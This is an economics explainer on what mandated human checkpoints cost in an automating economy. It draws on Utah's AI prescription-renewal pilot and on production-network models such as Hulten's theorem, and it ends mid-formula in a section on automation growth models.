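# Where human oversight requirements can last in an automating economy

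## What is a mandated human checkpoint, and what does it cost?

A mandated human checkpoint is a step in production at which a rule requires a person to approve, monitor or act. Production here includes the work of factories, hospitals, banks and software firms. Legislators wrote many of these rules before modern AI, when only a person could do the work, so requiring a person added little cost. Once a machine can do the work before and after the step, the person is there only because of the rule, and the requirement adds a cost.

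Prescribing medicine is a good example of this. State and federal laws in the United States have limited prescribing to licensed professionals for more than 100 years, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In January 2026 Utah began testing an exception through its "regulatory sandbox", a programme that lets officials set aside certain rules while a firm tries out a new technology. Under this programme, a company called Doctronic launched an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. The patient proves her identity and photographs the old label. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness, and decides whether a renewal fits clinical guidelines. It cannot start a new drug or renew a controlled one.

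The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes a doctor licensed in Utah the checkpoint. For the first 250 patients, the doctor must review and approve each drafted renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards, and after that they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, describes the first two thresholds as applying to each group of medicines separately, which would make the early phases much longer. In July, ABC News reported that doctors were still reviewing every order.

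### Five forms of checkpoint

A mandated human checkpoint is human oversight that a firm cannot drop without breaking a rule. Human oversight is the wider term, and researchers use it often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Firms can also adopt such oversight voluntarily, in which case they can drop it at any time.

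In the strictest form, a human approves every case, as in the first phase of the Utah pilot. Health insurance has a narrower version. By August 2025, six US states required a qualified health professional to make the final review before an insurer could reject a claim, according to the law firm Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025). The requirement covers only rejections, where a mistake would hurt the patient most directly, so an insurer's software can still approve claims immediately.

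Live monitoring requires a person to watch the system while it runs. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach for high-risk systems. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act as requiring overseers to be able to spot anomalies, stay alert to their tendency to over-trust the machine, interpret its outputs, and step in to reverse or disregard them. Work can continue during monitoring, but someone must be on duty, and paid, for as long as the system runs.

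A minimum staffing rule sets how many people must be present, regardless of how much they do. For example, an airliner must have two pilots on the flight deck. The cost of this rule rises with the number of flights, and a better autopilot doesn't reduce it.

Licensed sign-off rules require the human who approves a decision to hold a particular licence. Most state pharmacy and medical practice acts assume that a licensed human issues the prescription, according to another law firm's note, Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Utah had to promise not to enforce parts of its licensing law against Doctronic before the company's system could renew prescriptions. A licence also gives an injured patient someone to pursue. Nonalgorithmic relays an argument from researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that when a doctor renews a drug wrongly, responsibility runs through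 a named clinician, a licence, a board and a malpractice insurer; when software does it, responsibility runs through the developer, a contracted doctor who reviewed an earlier batch, a state agency, the pharmacy and a patient who clicked through the terms of service.

In the lightest form of checkpoint, the work goes ahead and a person audits a sample of it afterwards, as doctors will in the last phase of the Utah pilot. An audit can find a pattern of errors and lead to a correction, but it comes too late to stop an individual wrong prescription.

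Actual rules combine these forms. Utah's first phase requires a licensed person to approve every case, and an airliner's second pilot both meets the minimum crew number and monitors the flight.

### Wages, delay and the redesign that never happens

The obvious cost is the reviewer's pay. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour and reading an AI-drafted prescription renewal takes two minutes (both figures are hypothetical), each check costs $5. That is more than the $4 Doctronic charges for a renewal, but small compared with the cost of caring for someone with a chronic illness.

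Delay can be much larger. Nonalgorithmic puts an automated renewal at about a minute. If the request arrives in the evening and the doctor opens it twelve hours later, the patient waits 723 minutes: one for the machine, 720 in the queue, and two for the doctor's reading. The doctor's work takes 0.3% of that time. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI* compares the near-instant renewal with the older route, in which patients wait days or weeks for an appointment.

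How much a twelve-hour wait matters depends on what it delays. It does no harm to a patient with two weeks of tablets left, but it may seriously harm one who has run out of apixaban, a drug on Utah's list that prevents blood clots. Waits also add up when steps come in sequence. Suppose an AI agent takes a machine part through twenty design revisions, an hour each, and an engineer must approve each one before the next begins. With the same two-minute review, pay and twelve-hour queue, the engineer's time comes to 40 minutes, or $100, but the project takes almost eleven days instead of twenty hours.

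Paying for more reviewers shortens the queue, up to a point. In the simplest textbook model, with one reviewer and cases that arrive at random, the average wait is

wait = review time × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that is busy. At two minutes a case, a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time keeps people waiting 38 minutes on average; one who is busy half the time keeps them waiting two. The idle time nearly doubles the wage cost, from about $5.26 a case to $10. For most purposes that is a bargain, which means that long delays at a checkpoint are often a staffing decision and not a necessary result of the rule. The exception is when the reviewers do not exist. Doctronic's proposal to the state, which forms part of the agreement, reports a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of all but five of Utah's counties. No sensible wage conjures up a doctor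 by tomorrow morning.

The phases of the Utah pilot show that wages and delay can be cut separately. Moving the doctor's review from before the renewal to after it removes the whole delay but saves no wages, because a doctor still reads every case, at $5 each on the figures above. Reviewing only a 5–10% sample then cuts the wage cost to between 25 and 50 cents a renewal and leaves the speed unchanged. Actual savings are harder to establish. About three months into the pilot, the state wrote on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had no robust evidence yet on benefits. The plan lists time-to-renewal as a benchmark only for the last phase, so it provides no comparable figure from the period when doctors approve each case. Nonalgorithmic also cites data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between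 January and September, which means about three in four did not get the one-minute renewal.

A rule can also prevent a firm from reorganising the work around what the machine does well. This cost is the hardest to see, because a service that nobody built doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. Doctors renew long-term prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time partly because their attention is scarce. If an AI system questioned patients instead, a clinic might prefer to renew a drug every week and ask each time about dizziness or swelling. But if a doctor had to approve each renewal at $5, weekly renewals would cost $260 a year per drug, against $20 for quarterly ones, and no clinic would offer them. Adam Oskowitz, who co-founded Doctronic, told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried, that he expects AI to take over enough routine work for doctors to manage thousands more patients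 than they can today. He has an interest in saying so, but a practice of that size could not work if a doctor had to open every file.

Economists call all of these resource costs because they use up labour or time that could have gone to something else. A transfer, by contrast, only moves money from one party to another. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor. If the doctor's time is worth $25, that $25 is a resource cost. If the other $14 exists because the licensing rule keeps cheaper rivals out, it is a transfer from the patient to the seller. The distinction matters for measuring what a rule costs the economy, but it matters less for predicting who will defend the rule, since people defend transfers just as hard.

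These drawbacks have to be weighed against whatever the check protects. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed. Some drugs on the list need blood tests for safe use, and according to the *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper, public materials do not show that the system can see laboratory results. A doctor with the patient's chart can see them, but it is less certain that a doctor with two minutes and a long queue would look.

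### The economic vocabulary

A *task* is a single piece of work, such as weighing flour, shaping loaves or checking the oven in a bakery. A *job* is a bundle of tasks, and machines usually take over some of those tasks before they take over all of them. Checkpoints also generally attach to tasks. For example, the law reserves the decision to renew a drug for a prescriber, but a receptionist or a program may collect the patient's details.

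Flour is an *intermediate input*, something a business buys and uses up in making something else. The miller who sells it buys grain, electricity and haulage. The haulier buys diesel and insurance, the insurer buys legal advice, and the law firm buys the baker's bread. Economists call this web of purchases a *production network*. A slow step in haulage therefore raises the price of bread, even in a town with no haulage firm. The size of the effect depends on where the step sits in the network. Under certain conditions, economists can calculate it from an industry's sales using Hulten's theorem.

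*Productivity* is output per unit of input. Four bakers who make 400 loaves an hour produce 100 each. If a rule adds an inspector who bakes nothing, five people make the same 400 loaves, and output per worker falls to 80. A worse oven could cause the same drop. This measure leaves out any poisoning the inspector prevents, which is the usual problem with judging safety rules by output alone.

Two inputs are *substitutes* if one can easily replace the other, as margarine can replace butter. They are *complements* if each needs the other, as flour and an oven do. A second oven doesn't help a baker who has run out of flour. The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, is the percentage change in the ratio in which a producer uses two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. When σ is above one, producers switch away from an input that becomes more expensive so readily that its share of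 their spending falls. When σ is below one, they switch less, and its share rises.

A legal checkpoint makes a person a necessary complement to the software. However good the software gets, a prescription still needs a person's signature. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes how such complements, which he calls weak links, hold back growth even where no law is involved. People now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. If a job takes 60 minutes of drafting and two minutes of approval, approval accounts for about 3% of the time. If software cuts the drafting to one minute, approval accounts for two-thirds. Even if drafting took no time, the job would still take two minutes, so better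 software can make it at most 31 times faster.

### What AI agents can do in late 2026

The drafting side of that sum is shrinking fast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) track it for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They measure the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. In METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months, a pace of eightfold growth a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November 2026 update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and finds some capabilities still improving exponentially. Models lag behind in judgment. They designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them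 useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents can hand over increasingly long pieces of work, and a person has to decide whether each one is right. The human time and money this takes is the *verification cost*. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents already generate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them, and that people who face a stream of approval requests stop paying close attention. Under that load, a checkpoint either takes longer or becomes approval without careful review.

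Firms that would gain from removing the human know about the delay, and Utah shows how quickly a state may give them what they want. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact. Its members asked for a halt, but the pilot continued. A checkpoint is *contested* when its removal would bring large gains to parties able to press for it. A requirement that protects nobody may survive for years if its burden is too small to be worth fighting, while one that prevents real harm may be removed because it delays too much else. Where is the burden small enough, and the protection real enough, for a requirement to last?

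## How does one industry's requirement become a cost to the whole economy?

Freight firms sell mostly to other businesses, but consumers still pay for a rule that slows lorries down. Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each earn 1. Twenty work for freight firms, which sell all their services to shops for 20. The other 80 work in the shops, which sell goods to consumers for 100. Consumers buy nothing else, so GDP is 100.

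Suppose a law now requires a person to inspect and release every self-driving lorry, making freight 10% less productive. Its 20 workers deliver what 18 used to. Restoring the old volume would take about two more workers, who would have to leave the shops. If the shops kept their staff and used them to make up for the missing deliveries, the loss would be about the same. Either way, GDP falls by about 2%, even though freight sells nothing to consumers.

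### Hulten's theorem

Economists can get this answer without asking how the shops adjust. They use Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small productivity change in an industry changes GDP by that change times the industry's Domar weight, which is its total sales divided by GDP. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, give the general form, which for a fixed supply of labour and capital is

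d log Y = λ₁ d log A₁ + λ₂ d log A₂ + …

Here Y is the economy's output, A₁ is the productivity of industry 1, λ₁ is its Domar weight, and "d log" stands for a small percentage change. Freight's weight is 20/100, or 0.2, and 0.2 times 10% is 2%.

David Baqaee explains why this works in an essay for EconomicDynamics (2021). In a competitive economy, prices measure usefulness. A retailer buys freight until one more delivery adds as much to sales as it costs. So if retailers spend 20 of every 100 on freight, losing 1% of their deliveries reduces their output by about 0.2%. Similarly, the last person hired in freight adds as much to GDP as the last person hired in a shop, since otherwise some firm could profit by hiring one of them away. Workers do move after the new rule, but moving a few people between equally valuable jobs barely changes GDP, just as a small step from the top of a hill barely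 changes a walker's height. The calculation can therefore ignore these moves and count only the direct loss. Mathematicians call this the envelope theorem.

Retail's Domar weight is 1, even though shop workers add only 80 of the 100. If shops become 10% less productive, they waste the freight that went into the goods as well as their own staff's time, and GDP falls by about 10%. The two industries' weights add up to 1.2 because every good passes through both, so a law that made both 10% less productive would cost about 12% of GDP.

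Most checkpoints slow down only one kind of worker in an industry. Baqaee and Farhi point out that the productivity loss should then be weighted by the industry's bill for that kind of labour, divided by GDP. If GDP is 100, inspectors and dispatchers earn 8 of freight's 20, and a rule makes only them 10% less productive, the cost is 0.8% of GDP.

Ten percent of freight's 20 is 2, the value of the wasted work. For small changes, a checkpoint costs the economy about as much as the labour and materials it uses up. The production network determines who pays, but does not multiply the total. If a doctor's check of a prescription renewal costs $5, as in the earlier hypothetical, a hundred million checks a year would cost $500 million, or 0.05% of GDP in a $1 trillion economy. Many requirements look cheap by this measure.

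### Following the purchases

Industries in a production network often buy from one another in circles. To add up these purchases, economists make a table, Ω, with a row for each buyer and a column for each seller. Each entry is the share of the buyer's revenue that it spends on that seller. They also list the share of final spending that goes to each industry, b. The Domar weights are then

λ = b + bΩ + bΩ² + … = b(I − Ω)⁻¹.

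The first term counts what consumers buy. The second counts what the makers of those goods buy, the third counts what their suppliers buy, and so on. Each entry in the matrix (I − Ω)⁻¹, called the Leontief inverse, measures how much one industry relies on another through every chain of purchases that connects them.

In the two-industry economy, consumers spend nothing on freight, so freight gets 0 from the first term. Retailers spend 20% of their revenue on it, so it gets 0.2 from the second. If hauliers spend a quarter of their revenue on fuel, fuel's weight is a quarter of 0.2, or 0.05. If fuel companies also spend a tenth of their revenue on freight, that adds 0.005 to freight's weight. The extra freight needs a little more fuel, which needs a little more freight, but the additions shrink quickly and freight's weight settles at about 0.205.

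Calculating an industry's Domar weight doesn't require the Leontief inverse, because the industry's total sales already include every round of purchases. The inverse helps identify which industries depend on a checkpoint, including those that never deal with it directly.

### Rules that act like a tax

Suppose that instead of requiring inspections, the state limits the number of haulage licences, and the firms that hold them raise their prices by 10%. A lorry and its crew deliver as much as before. The extra money is a transfer from retailers to licence holders, so GDP still includes it. The only waste comes from retailers using too little freight and too many shop workers, because the price of freight is now higher than the cost of providing it.

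If σ between freight and shop work is 1, that waste is only about 0.07% of GDP, a thirtieth of what the inspections cost. Doubling the price increase to 20% nearly quadruples the waste, to 0.26%, whereas doubling the productivity loss roughly doubles its cost. Baqaee and Farhi (2017) prove in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium* that, starting from an efficient economy, the cost of a small productivity loss is its Domar weight times its size, while a small markup or tax costs nothing to a first approximation.

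The same distinction appears in trade. *Networks, Barriers, and Trade* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2024) treats a barrier that wastes goods on the way as a loss of productivity, and a tariff as a gap between price and cost. The loss from tariffs is approximately a sales-weighted sum of "Harberger triangles". Each triangle's area is the value lost when a tariff raises the price and reduces the quantity traded, which is half the product of the two changes.

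Even a small tax-like rule can still reduce GDP in another way. *Distortions in Production Networks* (Bigio and La'O, 2020) finds that distortions near efficiency have no first-order effect on productivity but open a "labour wedge", a gap between what an extra hour of work produces and what the worker can buy with the pay. Its size depends on the Domar weights. In the freight example, a 10% markup opens a gap of about 2%. If people respond by working fewer hours, GDP falls, although they gain some leisure.

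The other qualification is more serious, because no real economy is efficient to begin with. In an example with two industries that have equal sales, where σ between their products is 1, one charges 50% more than its costs and the other sells at cost. Consumers already buy too little from the expensive industry. If a licensing rule lets it raise prices by another 10%, GDP falls by about 1.1%. The same price increase in an economy without markups would lower GDP by 0.1%. If the industry that sells at cost raises its prices by 10% instead, the gap between their markups narrows and GDP rises by about 0.8%.

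Baqaee and Farhi (2017) estimate that removing all markups would raise US productivity by about 15%, compared with Arnold Harberger's famous 1954 estimate of 0.1%. Part of the difference comes from following markups through supply chains, which almost triples the estimated loss. They warn against taking the exact figure literally, because their database of firms may not represent the whole economy and they had to infer the links between firms from industry averages. But even a much smaller figure would mean that a small rule can do real damage if it protects firms with high markups.

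Markups also change the cost of rules that use up work. Suppose the shops in the first example charge 25% over cost, so goods costing 80 sell for 100. If freight still sells for 20, its Domar weight is still 0.2, but it now makes up a quarter of the shops' costs. Making freight 10% less productive then costs about 2.5% of GDP instead of 2%.

Most checkpoints both use up resources and act like a tax. Of the $39 for the video visit, $25 was a resource cost and $14 was a transfer. A regulator who wanted to keep the doctor but reduce the cost could try to lower the $14 by admitting more competitors. The $25 would fall only if each visit took less of a doctor's time.

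### When an industry's sales understate its importance

Hulten's theorem applies to small changes, but a law that requires a person at every step of a fast automated process may cause a large one. In their 2019 paper, Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with the electricity industry. Each had sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so under the theorem they are equally important. Yet a collapse in power generation would do more damage than a collapse in Walmart's productivity, because shoppers could go to other stores but electricity users would have no substitute.

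The difference is in how sales shares respond to the shock. Walmart's share would fall as customers left, while electricity's would rise because buyers would pay much higher prices for what remained. A large shock can be treated as a series of small ones, with Hulten's theorem applied to each using the Domar weight at that point. If the weight rises along the way, each further loss reduces total output by more than the last.

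The oil crises of the 1970s allow a rough calculation. Crude oil cost $3.50 a barrel in 1972, $11 in 1974 and $37 at its peak in 1980. Spending on it rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production fell 13% below its trend. Multiplying that 13% by oil's 1972 share of GDP gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. Multiplying it by the average of the two shares, 4.7%, gives 0.61%. The 13% figure is debatable, as they acknowledge, but accounting for the change in oil's share makes the estimated loss 2.6 times as large whatever figure is used.

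That method works only after the event, when the new share is known. To predict the cost of a shock, one needs to know how easily buyers can replace the input. Take an input that accounts for 4% of costs, and suppose that its supply halves while the supply of everything else stays fixed. In the simplest model Baqaee and Farhi use, output relative to its old level is

(0.04 × 0.5^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.96)^(σ/(σ − 1)).

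If σ is 0.1, the first exponent is −9. Since 0.5 to the power of −9 is 512, the bracket comes to 21.44, and output falls to 0.71 of its old level, a loss of 29%. Multiplying the share by the shock would give a loss of 2%.

The result is very different if workers can change industries. Suppose producers of the input become half as productive, but workers from anywhere in the economy can join them without losing any time.

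| σ | Output lost if nothing else adjusts | Output lost if workers move freely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 3.7% |

When workers can move freely between industries, the loss never exceeds 4%, even if buyers cannot replace the input at all. Workers move to the industry that is holding back the rest, and the cost is little more than their labour. So the cost of a checkpoint depends heavily on who may staff it. The right-hand column is the better guide if any clerk can do the job after a week's training. But if the law demands a specialist who takes ten years to train, and there are too few of them, the economy could be closer to the middle column for most of a decade.

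Output losses also grow faster than the shortfall. With σ at 0.1 and nothing else adjusting, losing 5% of the input reduces output by 0.26%, close to the 0.2% found by multiplying the input's share by the size of the shock. Losing 25% reduces output by 4.4%, while the same multiplication gives only 1%. Halving the supply reduces output by 29%, but doubling it raises output by less than 0.5%, because the economy then runs short of everything else. A government that adds reviewers to a badly understaffed checkpoint may therefore see output jump at first, then find that further hiring adds almost nothing.

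One bottleneck can also hide the cost of another. If two such inputs, each with a 4% share, both fall by half, output drops by 34%, only five percentage points more than when one falls alone. Restoring only one of them would therefore recover just those five points. An industry held up by two understaffed checkpoints may benefit little from removing only one, and a trial that lifts one requirement at a time could easily fail to show the benefit of lifting both.

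In their simulation of 88 American industries, Baqaee and Farhi drew on earlier estimates to set σ at 0.9 between the goods consumers buy, 0.5 between labour and purchased inputs, and 0.001 between different purchased inputs, which means almost no substitution. In their model, a large fall in productivity does far more harm in oil and gas than in retail trade, though the two industries have similar sales. Nearly every industry uses oil and gas, so consumers can't escape a shortage by choosing different products.

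These low values apply to whole industries. Individual firms within an industry are much easier to replace. A checkpoint that one company adopts voluntarily may cost that company a lot but the economy very little, because buyers can go to its competitors. If a law requires the checkpoint at every company in the industry, buyers can't avoid it by switching.

### Germany without Russian gas

Germany's loss of Russian gas offered a rare chance to test such models. In 2021 gas supplied 27% of Germany's primary energy, and 55% of that gas came from Russia. On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues estimated in *What if?* that a halt to Russian energy imports would reduce Germany's GDP by between 0.5% and 3% in the short run. GDP had fallen by 4.5% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The researchers expected firms to replace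 some of the energy and to shift production along the supply chain.

Many people in politics and industry expected much worse. According to Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023), Chancellor Olaf Scholz warned that "entire branches of industry would have to shut down" and called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that he said didn't work. In effect, he was predicting a σ close to zero.

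Russia cut off the gas that summer. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that Germany used about 20% less gas, with industry cutting its use by 26% and households by 17%. The economy shrank mildly for one quarter in the winter and then stagnated. Energy-intensive industries cut production sharply, but total industrial production fell only slightly. In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, presented at the Brookings Institution, the economist Tarek Hassan (2023) concluded that the shock may have been a major one for the chemical company BASF but not for the whole economy, and judged that events had confirmed the predictions.

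Moll and Schularick were assessing a forecast they had helped to write, though the figures for output and gas use are hard to dispute. A better reason for caution is that the shock was milder than the one the models were built to assess. The gas stopped months later than it would have under an immediate embargo. Germany had bought more than half its gas from Russia, but its consumption fell by only 20% because gas from elsewhere made up much of the difference. Moll and colleagues themselves stress that access to world markets protected Germany. Even so, the prediction of collapse was badly wrong.

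The episode also shows that σ for a given input depends on how long people have to adjust. A factory that loses its gas tonight can only stop, but with six months' notice it may be able to switch fuels, import the component that takes the most gas to make, or make something else. Bachmann and colleagues advised starting any embargo as early as possible, so that firms and households could use the summer to prepare. In the table above, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the loss from 29% to 6%.

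Checkpoints allow less of this adjustment than gas shortages do. A manufacturer without gas may use any fuel that works, but a firm under a human-approval rule may never use the most obvious substitute, a machine. Hassan noted that the German predictions assumed a working price system, in which scarce gas became expensive and everyone had a reason to save it. If a rule fixes the number of people at a step, firms can't use fewer people when they become more expensive.

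Firms can also train more reviewers, redesign products so that they need fewer approvals, or group ten decisions into one. Or they can buy from countries without the rule, much as Germany bought gas elsewhere. Buying abroad protects GDP but defeats the purpose of the requirement, because the work then goes ahead without a human check. A low measured cost to the economy can therefore mean either that the rule is cheap to follow or that firms are avoiding it.

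### Investment and long supply chains

All of these calculations treat the economy as if it started afresh each year, so they leave out the later losses from producing fewer things that last. When a builder completes fewer warehouses, the economy also loses what those warehouses would have helped to produce for decades. A restaurant that serves fewer meals causes no similar later loss, because people use up meals immediately.

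Ho, Lashkari and Sarte (2026), in *How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, extend Hulten's theorem to effects over time. They split each industry's Domar weight into an "impact" part, the effect on consumption now, and a "propagation" part, the effect on future consumption through investment. Propagation makes up 93% of the weight for American construction, while impact makes up 90% for food and accommodation. An industry's sales are therefore a good guide to the immediate effect of a shock, but a steadily worse one to its later effects. Over three years, shocks to goods-producing industries have a larger total effect than shocks to services, even though goods make up less than a third of the US economy.

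Ho and colleagues find much the same pattern without relying on their model, when they compare past GDP growth with productivity growth in each industry. They also apply the model to two recent events. The tariff increases of 2025 and 2026 fell largely on goods whose weights are mostly propagation, and the effects of the tariffs last. The recent rise in the price of imported oil fell on industries whose weights are mostly impact, and the effects of the price rise fade within a year.

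Someone deciding where to require human approval might find that a rule for restaurant kitchens and one for building sites would use the same amount of labour this year. But the building-site rule would also leave the country with fewer buildings next year, and if it were permanent, that loss would recur every year. Ho and colleagues study temporary shocks, so their percentages can't be applied directly to a permanent rule, but the building-site rule would probably still do more harm to the economy.

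Random changes in productivity create a different problem in supply chains. A checkpoint with only a few qualified reviewers adds to this variation, since the queue can double if one resigns and two fall ill. When inputs are hard to replace (σ below one), good periods don't make up for bad ones, because a shortage of one input holds back the others, while a surplus of it mostly goes to waste. If inputs were easy to replace, good and bad periods would roughly cancel out.

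Nakano and Nishimura (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance*, measure this effect across 174 American industries. They estimate an average σ of 0.49, with 86% of industries below one. For a single industry that uses its own product as an input, the average loss is approximately

½ × a/(1 − a)² × (1 − σ) × τ²,

where a is the share of costs that goes on purchased inputs and τ measures how much productivity varies. If a and σ are both 0.5 and productivity typically varies by 10%, output is 0.5% lower on average than it would be without the variation. If a rises to 0.6, which means a longer supply chain, the loss nearly doubles to 0.9%.

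In Nakano and Nishimura's full model, random variation reduces productivity by 2.3% a year and eventually reduces welfare by the equivalent of about 7% of consumption, compared with an economy in which every σ is 1. These figures seem too high. Baqaee and Farhi's 2019 simulation put the average annual loss from the same mechanism at 0.23%, a tenth as much. About one in seven of Nakano and Nishimura's estimates of σ is zero or negative, and a negative value makes no economic sense, which suggests noisy data. The evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

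Long supply chains also make simultaneous problems worse. In the earlier example, shops buy freight and freight firms spend a quarter of their revenue on fuel. If no input can replace another but workers can move freely, halving productivity in fuel alone lowers GDP by 4.8%, and halving it in freight alone lowers GDP by 16.7%. Halving both lowers GDP by 23.1%, more than the two losses added together, because the less efficient freight industry now needs twice as much of the more expensive fuel. An agency that assesses each new checkpoint separately would therefore underestimate the total cost of several along one supply chain.

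## Does the cost grow as everything else is automated?

Hulten's theorem gives the cost of a checkpoint at one moment. Software gets faster every year, but a doctor reads a file at about the speed she did ten years ago. A permanent requirement can therefore become more expensive even if its wording stays the same.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) provides a model for working out how much more expensive human oversight becomes as other work is automated. The model doesn't include laws, but it allows for tasks that machines never take over. A rule that permanently requires human oversight creates such a task.

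### Why a permanent requirement gets more expensive

In the model, output depends on a fixed set of tasks that are complements, so the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below one. A person or a machine can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and checks 20 forms an hour, which is $1.50 a form. A machine that costs $20 an hour and checks 10 forms an hour costs $2 a form, so the firm keeps the clerk. Once the machine can check 14 forms an hour, its cost falls to $1.43 a form and the firm switches.

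The clerk and the machine cost almost the same at the moment of the switch, so the switch adds almost nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950. In 20 years at that rate, a machine that matches the clerk today will be twice as productive as she is. At the computer industry's rate of 9.5 points, it will be more than six times as productive. A law that keeps the clerk therefore costs almost nothing in its first year, and most of the cost comes after the legislators who passed it have left office.

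The clerk's wage adds to this. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why live music keeps getting more expensive. A string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day, but rising productivity has raised pay in other jobs the players could take, so concert halls have to pay them more too. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. With σ below one, a task's share of total spending rises as it becomes relatively more expensive, and so does its weight in Hulten's theorem.

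The same process has happened in reverse with computers. They have become vastly more powerful, yet their share of American business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti take this as evidence that σ is below one. They base their exact value, 0.3, on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Those elasticities include the switching of whole tasks from people to machines, so σ between the tasks themselves should be lower.

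### What perfect machines would add

Leaving out a general productivity term, output in the model is

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y₁ is the amount of task 1 that gets done and α₁ is its importance. With σ below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term shrinks as more of the task gets done. In a competitive economy, each term's share of the sum equals the task's share of costs.

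Now let machines do some of the tasks infinitely well, and let those tasks account for a share s of costs. Their terms fall to zero, which leaves 1 − s of the original sum. Raising that to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the gain in output:

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.005 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
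| Half of all labour (33%) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 95% of costs | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| 99% of costs | 3.2 times | 7.2 times | 100 times |

At σ = 0.3, perfect automation of 95% of the economy raises output only 3.6-fold, because the other 5% limits total output. The last column shows how much the result depends on σ, which nobody has measured for a change of this size. Jones has used more than one value. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay on weak links, quotes a 19% gain from replacing half of all inputs. The formula gives that figure at σ = 0.2, but gives 35% at σ = 0.3.

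The formula also assumes that the remaining tasks get no extra workers. If all the labour and equipment freed from the other 95% could move into the last 5%, those tasks would have 20 times the resources and output would rise about 72-fold. As with a sudden shortage, the result depends largely on who is allowed to staff the checkpoint.

### Two speeds of automation

Jones and Tonetti add research to their model to turn this jump into a path over time. A fixed share of output goes to research, which produces ideas, and ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, so output rises and funds still more research. They call this a flywheel.

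They run the model at two speeds, each with three long-run outcomes: machines take over every task, the human share shrinks forever without reaching zero, or a small set of tasks stays human permanently.

If automation continues at its past speed in private business, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The three possible outcomes look the same in the growth figures for about 75 years, then diverge. According to Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a seminar the two economists gave in February 2026, income becomes infinite in about two centuries if machines take over everything. If some tasks stay human, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve, and nearly all income then goes to the people who do those tasks.

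In the second version, the whole economy improves at the computer industry's rate. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks must always stay human. The model is no longer meaningful when income is infinite, but the comparison still suggests that, at this rate of improvement, keeping an essential task permanently human would change the economy within the working life of someone starting a job today.

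The March 2026 draft is preliminary, and its numbers have since changed. In slides from May, Jones shows growth reaching 13% in the fast version, which he now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere". The blog Bayesian Investor, which discusses a newer version of the paper, dates the 13% growth to 2040 and gives σ as 0.2.

The slow version also sits close to a threshold. In the middle case, where the human share shrinks towards zero, growth explodes if a measure of the flywheel's strength is above one:

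Φ ≈ (people's own improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) ÷ initial growth.

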